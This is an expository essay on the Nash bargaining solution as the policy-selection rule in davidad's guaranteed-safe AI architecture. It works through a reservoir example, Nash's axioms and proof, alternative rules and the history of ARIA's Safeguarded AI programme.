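# Nash Bargaining in Guaranteed-Safe AI: The Case for It and the Objections

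## Where a bargaining rule enters a guaranteed-safe AI design

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical argument for their safety. AI companies today mostly test a model on many inputs and release it if failures are rare enough. In a guaranteed-safe design, engineers write a formal description of the part of the world in which the AI will act, then a formal statement of what must not happen there. A separate program checks a proof that the AI's behaviour satisfies that statement. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others. Dalrymple, who also writes as "davidad", had published his own version of the idea in December 2022.

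A proof can show that one way of running the AI is safe, but usually a great many ways are safe, and the people affected may want different ones. davidad proposed choosing among them with a bargaining rule, in which a program works out what each option is worth to each group and selects a compromise. In 2023 he specified the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950. He gave only one sentence of reasons, so most of the case for his choice has to be reconstructed.

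### What the proof settles

Suppose an AI controls the gates of a reservoir that serves farmers and a town. Its *policy* is the rule for setting the gates based on what it observes, such as the water level and the forecast.

The *world model* is a formal, checkable description of how the AI's environment can behave. For the reservoir, it would contain equations for inflow, evaporation and the load on the dam. Nobody can put a reliable probability on everything that matters, such as a freak storm, so davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposes a model that contains a set of probability distributions, with guarantees that hold even for the worst of them.

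The *safety specification* is a formal statement of what must not happen, or may happen only with a bounded probability. For example, it might require that water go over a dam in at most one year in ten thousand. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives a subtler example, an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have stayed unharmed had the AI done nothing. The *verifier* checks a proof, or a bound, showing that a policy meets the specification in the world model. A powerful AI that nobody trusts can find the proof, because the verifier is simple enough for people to check by hand.

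These three parts make up the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and none of them is a rule for choosing on behalf of people who disagree. The specification states which effects are acceptable, and the definition applies equally well whether one engineer or a referendum produced that specification. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers must show that their system is safe. The framework takes as given whose preferences count, and developers could in principle decide that alone. Dalrymple acknowledged this problem in his own programme, noting that a method for certifying AI systems against arbitrary specifications will work just as well on a specification that the affected people had too little part in writing.

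The specification also leaves a lot undecided by design. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), davidad proposed specifying the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a handful of bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, and leaving all of human values for later. Such a specification rules out the flood but still allows a policy that sends almost all the spare water to the fields in a dry July, or one that hoards it for the town. Each group could try to add its wishes as hard requirements, but if both ask for too much, no policy meets them all, and if they ask for less, several policies still do.

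*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls such disagreement a fundamentally unsolvable problem. It suggests that social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, might help in combination with techniques for pursuing several objectives at once. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contains a model along those lines, which treats an AI system, for a fixed input, as a function from the stakeholders' stated preferences to an outcome. The model makes the question precise but leaves the choice of rule open, since a function that always returns the first voter's favourite also qualifies.

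### The bargaining solver

davidad published the Open Agency Architecture as an early draft, and in March 2024 he added a note calling it largely outdated. It is still the clearest account of where the bargaining happens.

An agenda-setting system first helps human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services that davidad called elicitors then help them express their preferences in the formal language of the world model. In a May 2023 roadmap co-written with davidad, Turan, Collins and colleagues described a simple first version of this step. A participant lists the features of the decision that matter, the system proposes a measurable stand-in for each (for fairness, the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality), and the participant gives each stand-in a weight. The weighted sum is a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every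 outcome. A *party* is a stakeholder whose preferences affect the choice of policy through such a function.

Training comes next. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, runs inside the world model and searches for policies that do well under various weightings of the stated preferences. One run might count irrigation nine times as heavily as the town's reserve, another might count them equally, and a third might reverse the first weighting. This produces a range of policies with different trade-offs. During training, a verified simulator works out, with formal guarantees, ways the current policy could go wrong.

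The bargaining solver then calculates each party's utility from deploying each policy and selects a Pareto-optimal bargain, meaning that no other available choice would make one party better off without making another worse off. The selection may involve chance, for which davidad specified a verifiable source of randomness. His example was drand, a public network of servers that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals. He did not explain why the solver needs randomness. The most likely reason is that the best compromise can be a lottery between two policies, and a party that lost the draw would want to know that nobody had rigged it.

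Stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it. They decide whether to deploy the policy by weighted majority vote, or by another procedure that a weighted majority prefers. A small party can be outvoted, so the bargaining rule has to protect it from a bad bargain. davidad also suggested that the founding coalition might limit the top-level policy to some number of decades, after which people could choose again.

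The 2022 text names no rule for the bargain. Any procedure that ends on a Pareto-optimal choice would fit.

### The reservoir in numbers

Suppose training produces three policies and the verifier passes all of them. Policy A sends nearly all the spare water to the fields, policy C keeps it behind the dam for the town, and policy B splits it. If the parties do not agree on a policy, the current staff keep operating the gates by hand.

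That fallback is the *baseline* for measuring each party's gains. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point. A party's *gain* is its expected utility under a policy minus its utility at the baseline. If the farmers score manual operation at 50 and policy A at 62, their gain from A is 12.

| Policy | Farmers' gain | Town's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 30 |
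| C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Manual operation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The farmers' 12 and the town's 5 are measured on separate scales, and nobody has claimed that a point on one is worth a point on the other.

The parties may also agree to a lottery over policies. A party's gain from a lottery is the average of its possible gains, weighted by their probabilities, so a fair coin toss between A and C gives the farmers 6 and the town 3. The *feasible set* consists of all the combinations of expected utilities, here measured as gains, that the policies and lotteries over them can give. On a graph with the farmers' gain on the horizontal axis and the town's on the vertical axis, it is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 5) and (0, 6).

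The coin toss falls inside that figure, and B is better because the farmers still get 6 while the town gets 5 instead of 3. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible combinations in which no party can gain more unless another gains less. Here it consists of the edges from A to B and from B to C. Neither party has a reason to settle for anything inside the frontier, but the frontier runs from the farmers' favourite policy to the town's, so agreeing to stay on it leaves most of the choice open.

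The *Nash product* is the product of all the parties' gains, and the *Nash solution* is the feasible point, at or above the baseline, that maximises it. On the first edge, a lottery that picks B with probability *p* and A otherwise gives the farmers 12 − 6*p* and the town 5*p*. The product is 60*p* − 30*p*², which rises to 30 at *p* = 1. On the second edge, a lottery that picks C with probability *q* and B otherwise gives the farmers 6 − 6*q* and the town 5 + *q*. The product is 30 − 24*q* − 6*q*², which falls as *q* increases from zero. The Nash solution is therefore B. The product is zero at A and C because each leaves one party with no gain.

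B wins here without a lottery, but only narrowly. If B gave the farmers 5 instead of 6, the solver would do better with a lottery that picks B with probability 6/7 and A with probability 1/7, because the product would be about 25.7, compared with 25 for B alone. A public source of random numbers would be useful in cases like that.

### What davidad wrote about the rule

The Nash rule appears in the May 2023 roadmap, a few months before the sentence that defends it. Turan and colleagues called automated Nash bargaining a promising way to combine several people's preferences into a group decision. They reported that davidad had already written code for the two-party case, which maximised the Nash product with "Random Dictator" as the disagreement point. When the possible decisions do not form a convex set, so that a blend of two options may not itself be an option, their method lists the Pareto-optimal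 decisions, or a representative sample, and then finds the lottery over them that maximises the Nash product.

davidad gave the reason for using a bargaining rule in August 2023, in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. Problem 13 is an ethical one about pivotal processes, which are large-scale interventions that would end the period of acute danger from AI. davidad wrote that "we" have an obligation to propose ones as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", both by the citizens' own standards and from a "depersonalized well-being perspective". Where other entries cite literature, this one has "moral philosophy?" and a practical consideration, that engineers, governments and other stakeholders need to feel good about the work and to cooperate without hiding their goals. His solution was to accept differing models and specifications from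 all of them and to search for "a Nash bargaining solution with respect to the random dictator policy", which he said "balances fairness and Pareto-optimality".

Those last words are his whole published argument for Nash over other rules, and they also fit other rules. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had, and the egalitarian solution makes all gains equal. Both pick points on the frontier and have some claim to fairness. The Nash product includes only the parties' own utilities, so it serves only the "own lights" half of the obligation in the problem statement. The depersonalised half would need something more, perhaps a party assigned to represent it.

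The *random-dictator baseline* is a lottery that picks one party at random and lets it choose the policy. For the reservoir, this is a coin toss between A and C, worth 6 to the farmers and 3 to the town, so the parties would bargain up from those values instead of from manual operation. One commenter on the list objected that this baseline gives great power to any small group that wants an AI to hurt other people.

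davidad made a separate and more political argument in the spring of 2023, for bargaining in general. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, published it in an annex that he largely wrote himself. Someone who could race to build powerful AI alone has to decide whether to join a coalition that builds a safer form of it together. Joining is more acceptable, he argued, if there is a good story about how the parties will govern the result in a way that is better for everyone than the status quo. The architecture supplies such a story, because it takes separate goals, and even separate world models, from each stakeholder and bargains over the Pareto frontier. He stated the condition on which this depends: the decision-makers must believe that even the winner of a race faces a real chance of existential catastrophe. He thought that many already did.

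The idea has a precursor in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. They argued that stakeholders with conflicting preferences are more likely to keep collaborating if an AI system helps them find a policy that appeals to all of them.

This seems a sound argument for including a bargaining step, but it gives no special support to the Nash solution, since any rule that leaves everyone better off than the status quo would serve the same diplomatic purpose. The status quo also differs from the random-dictator lottery. A party that fears what another would do if it won the draw may prefer the status quo to the lottery, so a bargain that improves on the lottery for that party may still leave it worse off than it is now. davidad added that the approach has to include something substantive about who the powerful stakeholders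 are, and mentioned citizens' assemblies and elected representatives. Kolly and Segerie raised the same point as a criticism, asking whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future people, how much weight each would carry, and how anyone would evaluate each one's losses and gains.

### ARIA's programme

davidad took the plan to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research, where he became a Programme Director. The Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million behind it, set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check what another AI would do against a world model and a specification. In the 2024 thesis for the programme, Dalrymple gave the social questions to a subarea with the label TA1.4. Its teams would help groups of stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions"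 and make go/no-go decisions about deployment. He named no rule.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the subarea's call for proposals, dated 15 October, lists bargaining among its open problems. It asked which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best handle stakeholders' irreconcilable differences in goals, risk tolerance and preferences. ARIA offered £3.4 million to fund two to six teams for up to 18 months. It suggested that applicants might combine several specifications into one score for whole trajectories, or explore the Pareto frontier with multi-objective reinforcement learning and find a policy that implements the bargain in a reasonable number of iterations. Fourteen months after davidad proposed the Nash solution, his own programme therefore treated the choice of rule as a research question. He may still have favoured the Nash solution, since a funder has good reasons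 not to tell applicants the answer.

ARIA chose six teams, and its *Safeguarded AI* page gives their names and project titles. The projects cover AI that follows the law, formal models of society, governance of AI research organisations, privacy-preserving verification, deliberative specifications, and the aggregation of safety preferences by social choice. The last of these, under Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, comes closest to the bargaining question. The page lists no publications, and none of the titles mentions Nash bargaining.

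ARIA (2025) had offered a single £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October, for one organisation to do all of the programme's machine-learning research, but it then stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, davidad explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed, and he now expected many of the capabilities the programme needed to arrive without a dedicated team. The cancellation matters for the bargaining solver because the research would have trained and certified policies, and the solver needs a stock of such policies to choose from.

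Nora Ammann has since taken over as Programme Director, and davidad has become a Technical Advisor. In her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million to tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified software and models, and made cybersecurity the first application. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA has eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them, and has dropped a planned second round of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, a category that would include a reservoir. ARIA is inviting bids for a small number of further projects on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026.

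Bargaining remains an open concern in the new thesis. Ammann wants quantitative bargaining solutions that also work when information about the parties' preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain, which is harder than anything in the reservoir example. But the TA1.4 call has closed, and ARIA has already committed all the money for tooling. Ammann's second reason for the change of course was that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The situation in which davidad's political argument would apply therefore seems less likely to arise, though the argument may still be right about what would make a coalition acceptable.

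### Three premises

A fuller case for the Nash solution needs premises that davidad did not state explicitly. Three seem the most natural to add.

One premise is that the rule should not have to compare utilities between parties. The farmers' and the town's utility functions each have their own arbitrary units, and there is no way to convert one into the other. The Nash solution doesn't need a conversion. If the town multiplied all its utilities by ten, every product would also be ten times larger, and B would still rank first. davidad's insistence on differing specifications, and on improvements by people's "own lights", fits this premise, though he never mentions units or scales.

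Another is that each party should hold a veto against losses. The Nash solution considers only points at or above the baseline, so no party's expected utility is lower than it would have been without a deal. The textual support is better here, since the "fair Pareto improvements" of problem 13 and the promise to do better for everyone than the status quo both express much the same requirement. How much the veto protects a party depends on the baseline.

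The remaining premise is that the rule should follow from a few simple conditions, which parties who distrust each other could examine and accept before they know which policy the rule will select. That would suit a design in which people audit explicit assumptions and leave the rest to a checkable derivation, but davidad's own words don't support this premise, since they contain nothing about axioms.

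The argument also depends most on this last premise, because the first two cannot decide between the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which also needs no comparison of utilities and leaves nobody below the baseline. For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution meets three of Nash's four conditions: it lands on the frontier, treats parties in identical positions alike, and does not depend on the scale of anyone's utilities. It fails the fourth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing unchosen options, with the baseline fixed, leave the choice unchanged. Anyone who prefers Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky on axiomatic grounds is therefore relying on the fourth condition.

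## How Nash's axioms lead to the product of gains

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and asked what each should expect to get. He wrote down a handful of conditions that a sensible agreement should meet, including independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and proved that maximizing the product of gains is the only rule that meets them all.

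### The conditions

A bargaining problem is a pair (S, d), where S is the feasible set and d is the baseline. A rule *f* assigns to each pair one point of S, written *f*(S, d). The conditions link the rule's choices across problems, so the rule must be defined for every pair, including problems that nobody will ever face. Nash assumed that S is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), that it is bounded, that it includes its own edges, and that both parties gain at some point in it. The first three assumptions always hold when S comes from a finite set of policies and the lotteries over them.

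*Pareto optimality* requires that if S contains a point where both parties get more than they get at *x*, then *f*(S, d) is not *x*. A solver that satisfies this condition never deploys a policy when another available policy is better for both parties. The guarantee covers only policies that training found and the verifier passed, so the solver can still miss a better way to run the reservoir if no training run discovers it.

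Under the *symmetry* axiom, both parties get the same gain if the problem looks the same after they swap places. More exactly, suppose d gives both parties the same utility and S contains (*y*, *x*) whenever it contains (*x*, *y*). Then *f*(S, d) has the form (*a*, *a*). Nash described this as equality of bargaining skill. For an AI's policy, this means the solver uses only the numbers in S and d, so a town of 40,000 people counts as one party, and so does a group of a dozen farms.

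Nash built *scale invariance* into his account of utility rather than listing it as a numbered assumption. A utility function summarises a person's choices between lotteries, and those choices fix it only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. If *u* describes the farmers' preferences, so does 10*u* + 3. Scale invariance requires that if a party's utilities are rescaled in this way, the chosen point is rescaled in the same way. The dam's gates would therefore move identically whether the elicitor software scored the farmers' utility from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. Binmore (1988) argued in *Gauthier and Nash* that a bargaining theory without this property would be incoherent, since only the preferences are real and the numbers just describe them. The drawback is that the rule ignores any information about whose gains matter more.

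*IIA* says that removing options the solver didn't pick should not change its choice, provided the baseline stays the same. Formally, if S is a subset of T and *f*(T, d) is in S, then *f*(S, d) = *f*(T, d). Suppose the solver picks policy B for the reservoir, and engineers then withdraw policy C after finding an error in its proof. The solver should still pick B. Nash's intuition was that if two people would accept a bargain as fair when all of T was open to them, they should be willing to agree in advance to ignore options outside S, provided the bargain is in S. The condition that the baseline stays the same matters for davidad's design, because withdrawing a party's favourite policy would also move the random-dictator baseline.

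### The proof for two parties

We measure everything in gains, so the baseline is (0, 0). Since S is bounded and includes its edges, some point in it has the largest Nash product. Only one point does, because if (*x*, *y*) and (*x*′, *y*′) both had the largest product *m*, the point halfway between them would have the product (2*m* + *xy*′ + *x*′*y*)/4, which is larger than *m* unless the two points coincide. We call this point (*g*₁, *g*₂). For the reservoir, it is B, at (6, 5).

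Dividing all of the first party's gains by *g*₁ and all of the second party's by *g*₂ moves the product-maximising point to (1, 1). Scale invariance means that a rule that picks (1, 1) in the rescaled problem must pick (*g*₁, *g*₂) in the original. In the reservoir example, policy A moves from (12, 0) to (2, 0), B from (6, 5) to (1, 1), and C from (0, 6) to (0, 1.2).

The whole rescaled set lies on or under the line *x* + *y* = 2. To see why, suppose S contained a point (*x*, *y*) with *x* + *y* greater than 2. By convexity S would also contain the straight line from (1, 1) to that point. A fraction *t* of the way along it, the product of the gains is

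(1 + *t*(*x* − 1)) × (1 + *t*(*y* − 1)) = 1 + *t*(*x* + *y* − 2) + *t*²(*x* − 1)(*y* − 1).

When *t* is very small, the last term is negligible next to the positive term before it, so the product would be greater than 1. But the largest product in the set is exactly 1, at (1, 1), so no such point exists. None of the reservoir's corners has a sum above 2, since the sums are 2 for A, 2 for B and 1.2 for C.

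Next, we enclose S in a square T that has one side along the line *x* + *y* = 2, with (1, 1) at the middle of that side. For the reservoir, T can be the square with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Swapping the parties leaves both T and the baseline unchanged, so by symmetry *f*(T) lies on the diagonal, where the two gains are equal. By Pareto optimality, *f*(T) is the highest point of T on the diagonal, which is (1, 1).

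S lies inside T and contains (1, 1), and the two sets have the same baseline. By IIA, the rule must therefore choose (1, 1) from S as well. Undoing the rescaling gives (*g*₁, *g*₂), the Nash solution.

The Nash solution also meets the conditions. It is Pareto-optimal because raising both gains would raise the product. In a symmetric problem, it must lie on the diagonal, because any point off the diagonal has a mirror image with the same product, and only one point has the largest product. Rescaling a party's utilities multiplies every product by the same number, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Finally, a point with the largest product in T also has the largest product in any subset of T that contains it.

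The reservoir example shows how much the proof depends on IIA. In the original units, the corner (0, 2) of the square is an imaginary policy worth 10 to the town, but the town's best real policy is worth only 6. The proof solves the problem in which the town could get 10, then uses IIA to apply the same solution to the real problem. Anyone who thinks a party's best possible outcome should affect its share will object to this step.

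The argument extends to any number of parties. For *n* parties, the Nash product is (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ), the rescaled set satisfies *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ ≤ *n*, and T is any set that satisfies the same inequality, treats all *n* parties alike and is large enough to contain the rescaled set. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, replaces symmetry with anonymity, meaning that renumbering the parties renumbers their gains and changes nothing else.

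### Logarithms and weights

The policy that maximises the product of gains also maximises the sum of their logarithms, because a logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises. The sum is easier to interpret. If a party's gain *g* changes by a small amount Δ, its logarithm changes by about Δ/*g*. Close to the chosen point, the rule therefore behaves like a weighted sum of gains in which each party's weight is 1/*g*, so an extra unit counts for more when it goes to a party that is gaining little.

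Where the frontier is smooth, its slope at the Nash solution must equal −*g*₂/*g*₁, the slope of the lines along which this weighted sum is constant. For policy B, the weights are 1/6 for the farmers and 1/5 for the town, so these lines have a slope of −5/6. The edge from A to B has the same slope, since it drops by 5 as it goes 6 across. B is a corner of the frontier, where the slope of the lines can be anywhere between the slopes of the two edges, here −1/6 and −5/6. The weights give a slope equal to the steeper limit, which is why B won so narrowly.

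Computing the weights once and then using them in an ordinary weighted sum would be a mistake. With weights of 1/6 and 1/5, policy A scores 12/6 = 2, B scores 1 + 1 = 2, and C scores 6/5 = 1.2. A program that maximised this sum could return A, which gives the town no gain. The Nash rule never chooses such a policy, because the town's weight grows without limit as its gain approaches zero.

The line *x* + *y* = 2 from the proof also means that if the parties move from the Nash solution to any other feasible point, the percentage changes in their gains add up to zero or less. From B to A, the farmers' gain rises by 100 per cent and the town's falls by 100 per cent. From B to C, the farmers' gain falls by 100 per cent and the town's rises by 20 per cent.

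### What uniqueness is worth

A proof that only one rule satisfies certain axioms is a reason to use that rule only if the axioms are right. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that exactly one solution for two parties satisfies a different set of four axioms. That solution differs from Nash's, so uniqueness is not a special merit of the Nash solution.

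The axioms are also not equally important. Binmore reports a 1979 result by Alvin Roth that Pareto optimality follows from three other assumptions, which are that both parties gain something, that scale does not matter, and that IIA holds. Symmetry is not needed. For example, suppose a rule gave the farmers 6 and the town 3, although B offers 6 and 5. Multiply the town's gains by 3/5, so that the feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 3) and (0, 3.6). Scale invariance now requires the rule to choose (6, 1.8). But the new set lies inside the old one and still contains (6, 3), so IIA requires the rule to choose (6, 3), which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises whenever a rule chooses an outcome that is not Pareto optimal, provided that the feasible set includes every point between the baseline and each of its members.

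Without symmetry, the other axioms give a family of *weighted* Nash solutions, which raise each party's gain to some positive power before multiplying. Symmetry only makes the powers equal, so the argument depends mostly on scale invariance and IIA. How convincing those two axioms are depends on what the rule is for.

One possible purpose of the Nash solution is prediction, and Nash himself was asking a predictive question. In his example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions without money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but nobody can compare their scales. Binmore defended the solution only as a prediction. He wrote that it "has no merit as an ethical concept", because ethical decisions need comparisons between people's utilities and Nash's axioms rule them out. He thought the only question was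 whether the solution was accurate, as with 2 + 2 = 4.

Another purpose is arbitration, where an impartial third party chooses for people who have asked it to. Binmore traced this reading to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who compared several systems of axioms in 1953 as candidates for a fair arbitration scheme. davidad's bargaining solver is an arbiter in this sense. He was recommending an outcome rather than forecasting one, so Binmore's defence of the Nash solution doesn't support his proposal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) likewise wrote in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that their theory has only "peripheral relevance" to how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

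Finally, the product can serve as a social welfare function, which ranks every option for society instead of picking one bargain. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) derives it separately, measuring gains from an "origin" that represents one of the worst states for everybody rather than from the outcome of failing to agree. For the reservoir, the origin might be the collapse of the dam. Suppose a collapse is 50 points worse than manual operation for the farmers and 60 points worse for the town. The product is then 62 × 60 = 3,720 for policy A and 56 × 65 = 3,640 for B, and no lottery does better than A. The formula now selects A, even though A gives the town nothing beyond what manual operation would.

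Mandal and Gan (2022), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Nakamura and Kaneko's axioms to choosing a policy for a learning system with several stakeholders. This is the closest published result to what davidad's solver needs. They scored a policy by multiplying the stakeholders' expected total rewards, with zero reward as the baseline. Their axioms were Pareto optimality, anonymity, a continuity condition, and a version of IIA under which the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratios between each party's values for them. They proved that, if every state has at least four available actions, only the Nash product and formulas that produce the same ranking satisfy all four axioms. Maximising the worst-off party's reward violates Pareto optimality and their version of IIA.

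With two parties, anonymity makes a policy worth 1 to the farmers and 2 to the town tie with one worth 2 to the farmers and 1 to the town, since they differ only in who gets which value. Moving from the first policy to the second doubles the farmers' value and halves the town's. By the ratio condition, any other two policies related in this way must also tie, so a policy worth (2, 8) ties with one worth (4, 4). In the same way, any policy ties with one that gives each party the square root of the product of the original two values. Pareto optimality ranks these equal-value policies by size, so all policies are ranked by their products.

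The welfare argument and the bargaining argument for the Nash product both rule out comparing one party's units of utility with another's, and both need a zero point. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) presents the two arguments as parallel and independent, but a critic who rejects either of these shared features rejects both arguments.

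The choice of reading also changes which axiom is most open to attack. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) makes this point about a case where a welfare function already exists. IIA is then safe, because the option that is best in a large set by a fixed standard is also best in any smaller set that contains it. Scale invariance becomes doubtful, because a society with a standard for comparing people has no obvious reason to ignore that standard. Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash*, objected to Nash's welfare function on similar grounds, arguing that it can let a barely perceptible change for someone very badly off outweigh enormous changes for others.

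### Support from models of negotiation

Nash wanted a second way to derive his solution, without axioms. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other, and modelled the negotiation itself as a game between self-interested players. Economists call this line of work the Nash program, and *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004) describes it as an effort to bridge cooperative and non-cooperative game theory.

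In Nash's demand game, both players name the gain they want at the same moment. If the two demands are feasible together, each player gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get the baseline. If the town demands 2, the farmers do best by demanding 9.6, the most that is feasible alongside it, and if the farmers demand 9.6, the town can do no better than 2. Every such pair on the frontier is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by changing its demand alone. The rules of the game therefore do very little to determine which division the players reach.

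Nash's remedy was to make the players slightly unsure where the frontier lies, so that a higher demand brings a higher risk of getting nothing. At a player's best demand, asking for 1 per cent more must cut the chance of agreement by about 1 per cent, or the player would do better by asking for more or less. Since this is true of both players, a 1 per cent increase by either one moves the pair of demands equally far toward the frontier, which is the slope condition from the logarithmic form. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the equilibria that lead to agreement approach the Nash solution.

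*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) replaces the single demand with a sequence of offers. In one of its two models, the players take turns proposing a deal. After each refusal, the talks collapse with probability *p* and both sides get the baseline. In equilibrium, each side offers the other just enough to make accepting as good as refusing and making the next proposal. If the farmers would propose the gains (*x*, *y*) and the town would propose (*x*′, *y*′), then *x*′ = (1 − *p*)*x* and *y* = (1 − *p*)*y*′. Therefore *xy* = *x*′*y*′, so both proposals have the same Nash product.

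In the reservoir example, if each rejected proposal carries a 10 per cent risk that talks collapse, the farmers would propose about (6.59, 4.51) and the town about (5.93, 5.01), so whoever proposes first has an advantage. At a risk of 1 per cent, the proposals are about (6.06, 4.95) and (6.00, 5.00), and the advantage almost disappears. As the risk approaches zero, both proposals approach policy B.

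In the other model the players settle because they are impatient. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show that when one player is more impatient than the other, the result is a weighted Nash solution. Each player's gain is raised to the power of 1 divided by that player's discount rate, the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal. If the town discounted the future twice as fast as the farmers, and endless argument was worth zero to both, the farmers would get 8 and the town about 3.3.

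These models make the Nash solution a good forecast for two people who know each other's preferences and negotiate without much friction. Other games support other solutions. In 1984 the economist Hervé Moulin designed one whose equilibrium is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It begins with the players bidding for the right to make the first proposal, and Binmore thought its rules too artificial for the result to matter much.

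The forecast also weakens with a third player. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns to propose a division of a cake. If the cake loses no more than half its value to them with each round of delay, every possible division is an equilibrium outcome. Assuming that players ignore the history of the negotiation restores a single outcome, but Binmore and colleagues considered that assumption hard to justify in the two-player game. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's axioms extend to *n* players, but no non-cooperative model of *n*-person bargaining has become standard. A coalition that governs a powerful AI would probably have many more than two parties.

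### When software makes the choice

In davidad's design, the solver computes the bargain, so the parties play none of these games. No party has to guess where the frontier is or wait for its turn.

One could still argue that the solver stands in for a negotiation. Parties who know roughly what they would get by bargaining directly should accept a program that returns the same result without the risk that talks collapse, and a party who expected to do better by bargaining would stay out. This fits davidad's concern with what would persuade rivals to join a coalition. But then the solver should reproduce the whole predicted bargain, including the larger share for the more patient side. It would be odd to tell the town that 3.3 is its fair share because the farmers can wait longer. Using equal powers regardless would rest on a principle about how to treat the parties, which needs its own defence.

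IIA loses some support in the same way. Binmore defended it as a property of equilibria. In a game like Nash's, where the players' possible moves do not depend on which deals are feasible, removing deals that the players would not have reached leaves the equilibrium moves, and so the outcome, unchanged. This defense does not apply when a solver picks the deal, because the players make no moves. Binmore allowed that IIA is a candidate for a principle of collective rationality, if such a thing exists, but he refused to defend it in bargaining on that ground, which is the only one an arbiter can use.

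The strategic models do help indirectly with a different problem, how the parties agree on a rule in the first place. Treutlein studies agents who would benefit from cooperating but cannot communicate, and suggests the Nash solution as a Schelling point, an option people converge on because it stands out. Treutlein argues that it stands out partly because many separate axiom systems and negotiation models lead to it, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has fewer of both. Treutlein concedes that the Nash solution may owe some of its prominence to Nash's fame and to having come first. Stakeholders who distrust each other might settle on it for similar reasons, though they have less need of a Schelling point because, unlike Treutlein's agents, they can talk.

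The parties in davidad's design can still misreport their preferences to the elicitors, a strategic move that these models leave out. Nash assumed that each person fully knows the other's tastes, and Binmore likewise considered only games in which the players know each other's preferences. If the town's gain from policy B is really 5 but it persuades the system that the gain is 2, its weight in the logarithmic form rises from 1/5 to 1/2. Nothing in the axioms or the models of negotiation discourages this.

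## Choosing a policy without comparing utilities between parties

The obvious alternative to the Nash solution is the *utilitarian sum*, which adds up the parties' utilities and picks the policy with the largest total. For the reservoir, the gains add up to 12 for policy A, 11 for B and 6 for C, so the solver would choose A and the town would gain nothing. If the elicitor software had scored the town's preferences from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, the town's gains would be ten times larger, even though its preferences were the same. The totals would then be 12, 56 and 60, and the solver would choose C, while the Nash solution would still be B.

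The first premise in the case for Nash is meant to rule out such accidents of scoring.

### The missing exchange rate

The numbers come from choices between lotteries, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. To place B on the town's scale, an elicitor could ask the town what chance of getting C, and otherwise A, would be exactly as good as getting B for certain. If the town says five in six, B lies five-sixths of the way from A to C. The elicitor could then ask the farmers the same question about a chance of getting A, and otherwise C. If they say one in two, B lies halfway up their scale. These answers fix where B lies between each party's worst and best policy, but not how the length of the farmers' scale compares with the length of the town's.

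Adding the two parties' points therefore requires an exchange rate. If one point for the town counts as *w* points for the farmers, A scores 12, B scores 6 + 5*w* and C scores 6*w*. A wins if *w* is below 1.2, B wins between 1.2 and 6, and C wins above 6. The farmers will argue for a rate below 1.2 and the town for one above 6, so debating the rate repeats their dispute over water.

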